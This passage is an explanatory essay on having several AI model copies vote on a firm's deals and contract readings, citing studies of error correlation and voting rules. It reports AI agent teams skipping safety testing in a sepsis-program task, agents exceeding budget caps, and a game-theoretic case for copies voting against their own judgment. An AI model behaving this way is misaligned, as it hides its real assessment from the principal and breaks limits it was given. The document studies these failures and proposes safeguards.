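Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, a team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no program could do both, so the team had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for programs written by a single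 agent. With Claude Opus 4.7, the gap was 36 points. A model's behavior in a team on one task is a poor guide to its behavior on another. When the task was to build a news recommender that limits misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, the smallest of the five models tested.

The transcripts suggest *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave problems to others. Team members tested the complete program less often than a single agent did, so they noticed fewer harmful results, and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. The link was weaker on the news task.

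Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including having programmers review one another's work and telling each of them that they were personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the newer models on the sepsis task. Results were better when the manager appointed one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and authority to change any file. They were also better when the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and gave it to everyone. Combining these two measures was the most reliable approach on both tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the specification did not lead to more testing, and they infer that it made programmers more cautious in their own parts of the work.

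The tests used only Claude models and did not involve deals. Still, a firm that splits a contract among copies could easily adopt both measures. It would write down the limits that apply to the whole deal, such as the $42,000 cap including freight, and make one copy responsible for checking the complete contract, with authority to stop the purchase.

### Voters from other models

Different models have different weights, so their errors should overlap less than those of copies. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. At those values, the effective number of votes cannot exceed about 1.5 for copies and 2.1 for models from different families.

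Liu then compared self-consistency over twelve answers from the model Qwen3-235B with cross-model consensus. The second method chose among the same twelve answers by following a vote among Qwen and three models from other companies, each of which solved the problem once. Cross-model consensus did better on all seven tests, with the largest gains where self-consistency left room to improve. It raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6% on 674 olympiad problems, and from 36.7% to 56.7% on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. On school maths, where self-consistency already scored 96.7%, it added half a percentage point.

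Some of the gain could have come from the other models being better at maths than Qwen, but distinct models still beat a resampled model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on the 2024 competition in a separate comparison with equal panel size and average accuracy. The size of the gain is more doubtful, because something in the set-up seems to have lowered Qwen3-235B's scores. With self-consistency, it scored 33.3% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, while Bahuguna obtained 36.9% by voting with the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The gains might be smaller if the models performed as well as they can.

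Beating self-consistency is also a weak test for a firm that can choose its model, because the firm could instead find the best single model and use only that.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* made this comparison with nine models from seven families, which judged how two statements relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions written for the study and checked by legal experts.

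| Test | Voters | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between statements, MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relations between statements, SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation, AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

*The first three rows are from Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes and the last from Manrique and colleagues.*

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's failure to select more of those correct answers to shared errors. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though that figure may include questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic. Unequal skill probably mattered too. The 15 models averaged about 75% and the weakest scored 57.7%, but each had one vote. The panel still beat 11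 of its 15 members, so a firm with no idea which model was best on Colombian law would probably have gained from the vote, while a firm that knew would have scored six points lower with the vote than with that model.

Panels sometimes outperform every individual judge, as the 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* did despite being worth only 2.6 independent votes. But strong models from different companies can make surprisingly similar errors. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time when choosing between responses, with an error correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes. The study's main panel of ten judges, built from five weaker models, was worth about 3.5.

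### Questions that every model gets wrong

Any method that returns one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to one chosen model, will fail on questions that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of such questions β, so the method's accuracy is at most 1 − β. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, so β was 5.2% and the maximum accuracy was 94.8%.

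The correlation between pairs of models, ρ, does not determine β. Suppose three models each misread two of a contract's ten clauses, and every pair shares one mistake. If all three pairs share the same mistake, all three models misread that clause, so β is 10% and a majority vote gets one clause wrong. If each pair shares a different mistake, at least one model reads each clause correctly, so β is zero, but a majority vote gets three clauses wrong. Each model's accuracy and ρ are the same in both cases. On the maths problems, Chen estimated from the pairwise correlations that all 67 models would fail together on about 2% of questions, less than half the true rate.

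A low β also doesn't guarantee that a firm can reach the ceiling. On a mix of four tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and the ceiling was 96.7%. Chen tried four programs that chose a model for each question. The most successful achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which could have been luck. Another, a language model that read a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the model that was best overall. When the models disagreed, the wording of the question did little to indicate which was right.

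### When a weaker voter helps

Suppose the packaging firm's delegate decides 90 of 100 offers correctly, and the firm has it vote with two weaker models that each decide 80 correctly. When both weaker models vote against the delegate, they overrule it, which corrects a mistake if the delegate was wrong and introduces one if it was right.

If all three err independently, the two weaker newcomers correct 6.4 of the delegate's 10 mistakes and overturn 3.6 of its 90 good decisions, which raises the number of correct decisions from 90 to 92.8. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.4, which is closer to the measured values, the newcomers correct at most 3.2 mistakes and overturn at least 3.6 good decisions. Voting then produces at most 89.6 correct decisions, so the firm would do better to trust its delegate alone.

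| Voters | Correlation | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the delegate, each right on 90 | 0.74 | 90.3 |
| The delegate and two equally good models | 0.4 | 91.9 |
| The delegate and two models right on 80 | 0 | 92.8 |
| The delegate and two models right on 80 | 0.4 | at most 89.6 |

*The first two rows use the beta-binomial formula, the first with roughly the median correlation that Zhou and colleagues measured for copies. The last row holds for any pattern of errors with these accuracies and correlations.*

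These calculations rest on a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to split shared error into two parts. If two voters have error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the overlap due to correlation. For the delegate and one newcomer at ρ = 0.4, the terms are 2% and 4.8%. Exchanging a good voter for a weaker, more independent one shrinks the second term but enlarges the first. In tests with 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' judgments it rose slightly. (In both cases, the researchers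 inferred the judgments from the models' internal values, not their written answers.)

Hossain and colleagues saw the same trade-off in actual votes. Adding three Gemini models and five weaker open-weight ones to the panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 increased its effective votes from 1.4 to 3.8, but its majority fell from 93.3% to 91.5%.

Another model's overall accuracy therefore matters less than its accuracy on the cases the delegate gets wrong. The packaging firm can test this on its file of 50 old offers, which includes six that all three copies misjudged. A model that gets four or five of those six right is worth considering, provided it doesn't also misjudge many of the 32 offers that all the copies got right. The firm would need at least two such models to outvote the delegate. If it added only one to a pair of copies, that model's vote would affect the result only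 when the copies disagreed, so it couldn't correct an error they shared.

Instead of giving a single outside model a vote, a manager could review the offers on which it disagrees with the delegate. At ρ = 0.4, an outside model that is right on 80 of 100 offers would disagree on about 16 and expose 3.2 of the delegate's 10 mistakes. A second copy of the delegate, at ρ = 0.74, would disagree on about five and expose 2.3. The outside model would expose more mistakes, but the manager would have to read more than three times as many offers.

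### What the principal gives up by mixing models

Voters that run on other models are not copies of the delegate the principal chose and instructed. The packaging firm may have spent weeks adjusting its instructions until its delegate applied the price cap correctly and asked about freight. Another model may interpret the same instructions differently, so the firm would have to test each model separately, and again whenever a provider replaced one. It would also have to share its price cap and the dealer's documents with several AI companies instead of one.

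Models also bargain differently, as Opus and Haiku did in Anthropic's Project Deal. If three models split over whether to pay $41,500, one may have misread a clause, or they may just differ in how readily they settle, and the vote count would not show which. Different bargaining styles can be useful when the firm's own delegate settles too readily, because an outside model might vote against the deal. But the firm would then be letting a model it had not chosen as its negotiator influence how hard it bargains. It could avoid this by asking outside models only questions with a definite answer, such as who pays for freight, and leaving the price to its own delegate and a manager.

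## Voting on whether to accept a deal

When the dealer makes a final offer, the firm can have other copies vote on whether to accept it before committing $41,500. The copy that negotiated may be too inclined to accept, because it has spent the whole conversation working towards a deal.

### The procedure

The firm's software can run the vote in five steps.

1. It stores the dealer's complete offer and the firm's instructions as one fixed text. If the dealer later changes a term, the old vote no longer counts.
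2. It sends this text, with the same question, to several fresh copies that took no part in the negotiation.
3. It collects an answer from each copy in a fixed format, either a vote to accept or refuse, or the highest price the firm should pay on these terms.
4. It applies a rule that the firm chose beforehand, such as a majority.
5. It accepts, refuses or asks the principal. If a copy fails to answer, or the offer is about to expire before the principal replies, it refuses by default.

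The voters should be fresh copies because the negotiating copy's judgment depends on everything the dealer has told it. They should also answer without seeing one another's votes. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) tested Llama 3 models on exam-style questions and found that groups decided better when each member first wrote its own answer.

The software should also limit how many votes it holds for one dealer. If a vote wrongly accepts a bad offer 2.8% of the time, a dealer who submits ten slightly different bad offers has about a 25% chance of getting one through, assuming the errors are independent.

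### Majority, unanimity or a single yes

A bad deal is one that the firm would not want if it knew all the facts. Suppose each of three copies accepts a bad deal 10% of the time and refuses a good one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts 2.8% of bad deals, by Condorcet's formula. If the firm requires all three to vote yes, it accepts only 0.1% of bad deals. But it also refuses 27.1% of good deals (1 − 0.9³), because one copy's error is enough to reject a deal.

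| Rule for accepting | Bad deals accepted (ρ = 0) | Good deals refused (ρ = 0) | Bad deals accepted (ρ = 0.5) | Good deals refused (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy decides | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| At least one of three votes yes | 27.1% | 0.1% | 17.4% | 3.9% |
| At least two vote yes | 2.8% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| All three vote yes | 0.1% | 27.1% | 3.9% | 17.4% |

*The columns for ρ = 0.5 use the beta-binomial model of correlated votes.*

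Correlation weakens the majority vote and also makes unanimity less extreme. Three copies that share their errors are more likely to all accept the same bad deal, but they also tend to wrongly refuse the same good deals, so the firm loses fewer of them. At ρ = 0.74, the value used earlier for copies of one delegate, a firm that requires unanimity accepts 6.6% of bad deals and refuses 13.6% of good ones.

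### Choosing the rule from the costs

Which rule is best depends on what each mistake costs. Let b be the share of bad deals among the offers that reach a vote, L the loss from accepting a bad deal, and G the gain the firm misses by refusing a good one. After k yes votes, accepting has the lower expected cost if

P(k yes votes | good deal)/P(k yes votes | bad deal) > R, where R = bL/[(1 − b)G].

The left side measures how strongly the votes favour the deal, and R is how strong that evidence must be. With independent copies, three yes votes are 729 times as likely for a good deal as for a bad one, and two yes votes are 9 times as likely. Majority voting is therefore best when R is between 1/9 and 9, and the firm should require unanimity only if R is above 9.

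At ρ = 0.5, three yes votes are only about 21 times as likely for a good deal as for a bad one, and two yes votes are only 1.7 times as likely. Copies mostly split on offers that the model finds hard, and the majority is often wrong on those. Unanimity is therefore the better rule when R is between 1.7 and 21. If R exceeds 21, the firm should refuse even when all three copies vote yes.

Suppose half the offers that reach a vote are bad, a bad deal costs the packaging firm $6,000, and refusing a good deal costs it $1,500, so R is 4. If the copies were independent, mistakes would cost the firm an average of $105 per offer under a majority rule and $206 under unanimity. At ρ = 0.5, the averages are $330 and $246, so unanimity becomes the better rule even though each copy is as accurate as before.

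Asking the manager to decide split votes is better still. At ρ = 0.5, three copies split on 13.5% of offers. If the manager always decides those correctly, the only remaining mistakes are the unanimous ones, which cost $144 per offer. Even if each review takes $100 of the manager's time, the total is $158 per offer.

### Stated valuations

A yes vote does not show whether a copy rated the deal a bargain or barely acceptable. The software can find this out by hiding the price and asking each copy for the most the firm should pay on these terms. Suppose five copies answer $40,800, $41,200, $41,900, $42,300 and $60,000, the last by mistake, and the dealer wants $41,500.

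Three of the five valuations are above the price, so there are three yes votes. The *median*, or middle value, is $41,900. It is above the price exactly when a majority of the valuations are, so comparing the median with the price always gives the same decision as a majority vote. Requiring four yes votes is the same as comparing the price with the second-lowest valuation, $41,200, and requiring unanimity is the same as comparing it with the lowest, $40,800. The firm would refuse the deal under either of these stricter rules.

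But the median also shows the margin, which is only $400 here. A firm that worries more about bad deals than missed ones can require a margin of $1,000, which is easier to relate to its costs than a required number of votes. If the dealer raises the price to $42,000 without changing the other terms, the software can refuse without another vote.

A single slip has raised the average of the five valuations by thousands of dollars, to $45,240. Without such slips, the average is more precise than the median. If the copies' separate errors follow a bell curve, averaging five valuations cuts the typical error to 45% of a single copy's, while taking the median cuts it to 54%. A firm can reasonably accept the median's lower precision in exchange for protection against a misplaced digit.

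### When each condition passes but the deal fails

Suppose the firm wants the machine only if the price is fair and the warranty is adequate, and three copies judge the offer as follows.

| | Is the price fair? | Is the warranty adequate? | Accept the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each copy's answers are consistent. Two of the three copies find the price fair and two find the warranty adequate, which together mean that the firm should accept, yet two vote to refuse. Philosophers and legal scholars call this the *discursive dilemma*, and it also arises in courts where several judges decide a case together.

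The firm therefore has to choose beforehand whether the copies vote on the whole deal or on each condition separately. Separate votes lose fewer good deals, because a copy that misjudges the warranty can still vote correctly on the price. If each copy judges each condition correctly 90% of the time, independently, a vote on the whole deal refuses 9.5% of the deals that meet both conditions, while separate votes refuse 5.5%. With five conditions, the figures are 37% and 13%. However, separate votes are slightly more likely to accept a bad deal. When one of two conditions fails, they accept the deal 2.7% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a vote on the whole deal.

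Voting on each condition separately makes sense only if the firm needs every condition to be met. If a low enough price would make up for a short warranty, then whether the warranty is acceptable depends on the price, and the copies should value the whole package instead. When the two ways of counting give different results, as in the table, the software has a good reason to ask the principal.

### Would copies vote honestly?

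These calculations assume that each copy votes according to its own reading of the offer, which economists call *sincere* voting. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that this can be irrational even when all the voters want the same outcome.

A vote matters only when it changes the result. Suppose the firm accepts a deal only if all three copies vote yes, good and bad deals are equally common, and accepting a bad deal is as harmful as rejecting a good one. If one copy thinks the deal is bad, its vote changes the result only when the other two vote yes. If those two are voting sincerely, two copies have judged the deal good and one has judged it bad, so the deal is nine times as likely to be good as bad. The copy should therefore vote yes, against its own judgement.

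If every copy reasons this way, a yes vote no longer carries much information. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) applied this argument to juries that must be unanimous to convict. It showed that such juries may often convict innocent people and acquit guilty ones, and that enlarging the jury may make wrongful convictions more likely.

The firm's three copies can illustrate the result. Let s be the chance that a copy votes yes although it thinks the deal is bad. It then votes yes on good deals with probability 0.9 + 0.1s and on bad ones with probability 0.1 + 0.9s. A copy that thinks the deal is bad has no reason to prefer either vote when

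[(0.9 + 0.1s)/(0.1 + 0.9s)]² × (0.1/0.9) = 1,

which gives s = 3/13, or 23%. With this strategy, the copies accept 2.9% of bad deals and refuse 21.3% of good ones. Sincere votes under a majority rule would make fewer errors of both kinds, at 2.8% each. With twelve strategic copies, acceptances of bad deals rise to 7.0%.

These copies share a goal, so conflict between them does not explain the result. *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) showed that a group with a shared goal has at least one best way of voting, and that no member can improve on it by voting differently, since any improvement would mean that it was not the best. Rational voters with a common goal therefore have a stable way of voting that does at least as well as voting sincerely. In the example, the strategic copies' average error is 12.1%, compared with the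 13.6% that sincere copies would make under the same rule. The error rate is high because the firm chose a poor rule, and the copies can only partly compensate for it.

If the firm chooses a voting rule that fits the costs of its mistakes, each copy has good reason to vote sincerely. Under majority rule, a copy's vote matters only when the other two disagree, and then its own reading is the best guide. A firm with R = 20 has good reason to require unanimity from independent copies, and a copy that knows this should vote no when it thinks the deal is bad. But a copy that assumes the two mistakes cost the same might vote yes anyway, which would defeat the purpose of requiring unanimity. The simplest safeguard is to ask each copy for its own judgment without telling it that others are voting.

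Referring split votes to a person also helps. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) replies to Feddersen and Pesendorfer by allowing jurors to communicate, or allowing a mistrial when they disagree. In both cases it identifies conditions under which sincere voting is rational and unanimity does better than any other rule. Asking the manager is the firm's equivalent of a mistrial. Because a single no vote sends the deal to the manager instead of rejecting it, a copy with doubts has little reason to hide them.

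### Copies that lean towards yes

A delegate may be far more likely to accept a bad deal than to refuse a good one. Models have shown a similar bias in live trading calls. For *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang recorded daily calls made separately by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. On 189 occasions, all three made a Buy or Sell call on the same stock on the same day. All three chose Buy on 97.0% of these occasions in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall in the market.

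When the three models voted Buy or Sell, the majority was right about the stock's direction over the next month 59.9% of the time, about the same as the average model's 60.1%. Three independent models of that accuracy would have reached 64.9% by voting. Voting didn't help because the models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made their three calls equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Some of the correlation is automatic, because when all three models choose Buy, the stock's next move makes them all right or all wrong.

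However, Zhang's figures leave out Holds, and a firm deciding on a purchase would count a Hold as a no. Claude alone made 1,109 calls, so most of the time at least one of the other two models made no call. In calm markets, Claude's calls were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the unanimous Buys. Requiring three Buys may therefore have filtered out some bad purchases. The evidence is thin, since only 97 unanimous Buys occurred in calm markets and many covered overlapping periods. These were also three different models, and copies of one model would probably agree more often.

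The best voting rule changes if the copies lean towards accepting deals. Suppose each copy independently accepts 98% of good deals and 30% of bad ones. Exactly two of three copies will then vote yes on 5.8% of good deals and 18.9% of bad ones. A two-to-one vote in favour is therefore evidence against the deal, because copies like these rarely reject a good one. Even if both mistakes are equally harmful and good deals are as common as bad ones, the firm should require a unanimous vote to accept. It can check for this lean by counting its delegate's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately on old offers.

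### What a vote comes too late to fix

A vote can stop a bad deal but cannot improve its terms. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated car sales with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty, and each side had its own randomly chosen priorities. In the 123 sedan negotiations, the final price depended strongly on the first price proposed and only weakly on how important price was to either side.

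The study did not assign opening prices at random, so some of the link may have another cause. But if a dealer's opening price of $48,000 raises the final price, the voters can only accept or refuse the result. The opening price might also influence voters who read the transcript, which is another reason to use fresh copies and hide the price when asking for valuations. To get a better price, the firm would have to act before the vote, for example by deciding its opening bid in advance and making it first.

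Delegates can also settle too early. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell cars, electronics and houses. The researchers tested five different budgets for the buyer and told buyers to get the lowest possible price. The average discount shrank as the budget grew, with a gap of almost nine percentage points between some budgets. Buyers with plenty of money tended to accept any price within their budget. Some older models paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller what they could spend.

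A vote would probably not correct this, because voters with the same instructions would also see that $41,500 is below the $42,000 cap. The firm could instead give the copies a lower target price and leave the cap out of their instructions, so that they cannot reveal it.

Sometimes a deal that would benefit every group is never put to a vote. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a single model play the representatives of three groups. One representative requested a plan, another chose the one plan to offer, and all three voted on it. If anyone voted no, every group received a fallback payoff. In one game the fallback was 41, 42 and 42 points for the first, second and third groups. The second representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. That offer would have given the second group nine points less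 than the fallback, so its representative voted no and every group got the fallback.

Ali ran 60 games of this kind with Qwen3-Next-80B. The representative whose group stood to lose always requested a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer offered one in only six games. A second copy of the proposer, which also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, offered one in 31. Across both versions, the representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the losing group's representative rejected all 83 that would have harmed it. The voters knew their exact payoffs, which made the task easier than judging a contract.

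In the same way, five copies might refuse the dealer's offer even though an extra six months of warranty would have satisfied them and cost the dealer little. The firm could ask every copy that votes no to name the smallest change that would make it vote yes, and send the dealer the most common request as a counteroffer.

Copies of one delegate all work for the same firm, so there is no minority to protect, and the firm should choose its voting rule by how much harm mistakes would do. Ali's results also seem to favour unanimity, but the voters represented groups with different interests. In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, voters using majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers in which the groups' interests conflicted, every time at one group's expense. Under unanimity, they passed only two, and both helped every group.

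### Errors that a program can rule out

Some bad deals are bad by simple arithmetic. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models negotiate supply contracts in which a buyer orders q units for a total payment T. The buyer resells each unit for $60, but does not know in advance how many customers there will be. Its expected profit is

60 × E[min(D, q)] − T,

where D is demand and min(D, q) is the number of units it can sell. If demand averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10, a buyer that orders 50 units can expect to sell about 39 and take in $2,350. A copy that multiplies 50 by $60 expects $3,000, and might happily pay $2,600 for a loss of $250.

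The instructions required both sides to reject any contract that would lose them money, but one side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, in 0.6% between mid-tier models and in none between the strongest. Almost all the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that do not reason at length. Of 138 loss-making contracts, 109 involved a buyer who overestimated revenue and 29 involved a seller who accepted less than its costs.

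A vote could correct occasional slips in the calculation, but not a habit of ignoring unsold stock. Liang and Xu do not report how often a model repeats its mistake on the same contract, so the share of each kind of error is unknown. This hardly matters in practice, because the strongest models made no such errors and a few lines of code can calculate the profit exactly. Liang and Xu recommend an automated profit check for weaker models. Loss-making contracts accounted for only 12% of the value that the negotiators failed to create, while 63% came from contracts that were profitable for both sides but could have been better, which neither a vote nor a profit check would improve.

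Budget limits are even simpler to check. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, buyers had instructions to reject any price above their budget, but they exceeded it in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, depending on the model. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer overall but did not have the lowest rate, overspending 2.73% of the time. A buyer most needs the limit when the budget is below the retail price, and all the violations occurred in that situation.

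If three independent copies each miss 10% of overspends, a majority vote would still let 2.8% through. A program that compares the total with the cap lets none through. The firm should put this check in the software that sends the acceptance, so that the copies cannot override it, whatever the dealer tells them or however they vote.

The firm still has to define what the total includes. With the 2% discount and $900 freight from the earlier example, the dealer's $41,500 offer comes to $41,570 before tax, which is within the $42,000 cap, but 6% tax on the machine raises it to $44,010.20. The figures given to the program also have to be correct. If a copy records freight as included when the buyer has to pay for it, the program will add nothing for freight and approve a total that is $900 too low.

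## Cross-checking how copies read contract terms

The firm can catch many misread terms, such as who pays for freight, by having several copies read the contract separately and comparing what they report. The comparison gives the firm a set of answers and a list of passages a person should check.

### The procedure

Suppose the dealer also offers a maintenance contract for the labelling machine at $3,600 a year. The firm's software sends the contract to three fresh copies, and each fills in the same form without seeing the others' answers. Each field requires a short answer and the exact words in the contract that support it. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used a form of this type with 26 fields, including price, renewal, liability and termination. A copy should also be able to report that the contract has no relevant clause, because otherwise it may invent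 an answer. *ContractEval* (2025) included this option.

The software checks that each quotation appears in the contract, then compares the answers field by field. For longer answers, a model judges whether two answers mean the same thing. Under the strict criteria in *LegalHalluLens* (2026), the parties, amounts, periods and exceptions must all match, and "may" does not match "must". When answers differ, the software shows a person the competing answers and the clause.

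Three readings of a contract are cheap, since one reading by a leading model cost between $0.15 and $0.46 in tests by Lincoln and colleagues. The researchers work for Onit, which built a rival system, but their results for individual fields are still useful. They scored each field from 0 to 1, counting both wrong and missed answers. On 24 public contracts, the five leading models scored 0.97 or 0.98 for naming the parties, but only 0.57 to 0.67 for the renewal term and 0.25 to 0.48 for the annual value. Lincoln and colleagues suspect that loosely defined fields and strict scoring explain much of the gap. A form that asks for "annual value" should therefore specify whether to include tax and optional services.

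### One clause, two readings

The maintenance contract contains this clause:

> This agreement runs for one year from 1 March 2027 and renews for further one-year terms unless either party gives notice at least 60 days before the end of the initial term.

The three copies return these forms.

| Field | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $3,600 a year | $3,600 a year | $3,600 a year |
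| Renewal | Automatic, yearly | Automatic, yearly | Automatic, yearly |
| When the firm can stop renewal | End of any year | End of any year | End of the first year only |
| Liability cap | $10,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Termination for breach | After 30 days' notice | After 30 days' notice | After 30 days' notice |

The contract sets the liability cap at $10,000, but Copy 2 reported it as $100,000. This is a random extraction error, which a vote will usually remove.

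The copies disagree about renewal because the text is ambiguous. Copies 1 and 2 assume that the notice rule applies every year. Copy 3 takes "initial term" literally, and on that reading the firm has one chance to leave, around the end of December 2027, after which the contract keeps renewing. The vote is two to one for the reading that suits the firm, but it does not bind the dealer, who can point to the words "initial term" if the firm tries to leave in 2029. The firm needs to know about the ambiguity before it signs, when it will probably be easier to get the dealer to replace "initial term" with "current term".

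Copies can also disagree because the software worded the question differently. If it asks one copy whether the firm can leave after the second year and another whether the firm is committed after the second year, both may answer yes. A vote on those answers would mostly show which wording the software used more often. The firm should choose one wording and ask every copy again.

### Telling ambiguity from error

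*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that asking a model what a legal term means assumes the term has one correct meaning. So does using a form with one space per field. The software can avoid this assumption by asking copies to apply the clause to particular cases.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn this into a score. Each reader answers two questions about a case: does the text permit it, and does the text prohibit it? With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the reader's judgment is

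x = (permits + 1 − prohibits)/2.

Each reader's value is 1 if the reader answers that the text permits the case, 0 if the reader answers that the text prohibits it, and ½ if the reader answers yes to both questions or no to both. If x̄ is the average value over all readers, the disagreement score is 4x̄(1 − x̄), which ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose the firm gives notice in November 2028 to leave at the end of the second year. Copies 1 and 2 have x = 1 and Copy 3 has x = 0, so x̄ is 2/3 and the score is 0.89. For notice in November 2027, all three copies have x = 1 and the score is 0, so the problem lies in the later years. If all three copies had answered no to both questions about 2028, each would have x = ½ and the score would be 1. Asking both questions can therefore reveal an ambiguity even when the copies give identical answers.

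A simpler method is to ask a copy whether the clause is ambiguous. Dong and colleagues found that this failed on policies written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, while the case-based method worked. But they also cite a study by Hall and Paschal in which a model's clarity ratings predicted which prediction-market contracts people would later dispute, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

The size of the majority does not show whether a disagreement is an error or an ambiguity. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models from different developers turn ten provisions of EU law into decision trees, then used software to find cases where the trees gave different results. Eight models split four to four on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that police would use to categorise people by race. They disagreed over the scope of an exception that the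 European Commission and civil-society groups also read differently. In a case about a gym contract, two models found a term unfair and one did not. The lone model was wrong because it required both of two conditions when either was enough. The renewal clause also divides the copies two to one, but there the minority has a good argument.

In the gym case, two of the models also misread another part of the provision in the same way. Vernie and Grabmair note that their method, which compares the models' trees, cannot detect such shared errors.

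### How often identical questions get different answers

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this with 500 US federal appeals court cases in which the judges had split two to one. A model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and the tested models had to choose a winner. The three main models answered each question 20 times at temperature 0. The researchers counted a model as unstable on a question if any of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

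| Model | Unstable questions | Answers that matched the court's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |
| o1 | 28% | Not reported |

*OpenAI's o1 answered only 50 of the questions, at its fixed temperature of 1.*

Claude's answers were far more stable than GPT-4o's but matched the court's no more often. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the arguments were weighed. Most of these disagreements therefore reflect questions that were hard to settle, as the judges' split suggests, and a vote would not have resolved them.

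Three copies would miss many of the questions that the model answers inconsistently. If it favours one party in 14 runs out of 20, three copies all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and nine copies all agree only 4% of the time. If the split is 19 to one, even nine copies all agree 63% of the time. A few copies are enough to find the most evenly split questions, but finding the others takes more copies.

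Newer models seem more consistent, though researchers have mostly tested them on easier questions. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), several models decided a simulated accident case with a clear legal answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every run. GPT-4o did so 90% of the time, so this case was probably much easier than the appeals. On law-school admission questions, Ku found that leading models gave the same answer in all five samples 89% to 95% of the time. When they were wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer all five times.

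The closest test of a fixed form comes from medicine. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked GPT-5 eight questions about each of two cancer papers and repeated every question 30 times. Overall stability was 92.3%, and 11 of the 16 questions got the same answer every time. On several of the others, GPT-5 alternated between the experts' consensus and the answer of an expert who disagreed with it. Disagreement among copies of a strong model may therefore be a fairly good sign that people would disagree too.

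### Changing the question

Repeating a question in the same words cannot reveal an error caused by its wording. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models in nine wordings. One wording asked whether John was covered, another whether he was *not* covered, and a third whether the model disagreed with the statement that he was covered. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in all nine wordings for only five of the 138 disputes. Across all the models, the verdict stayed the same in nine of 2,070 model-dispute pairs.

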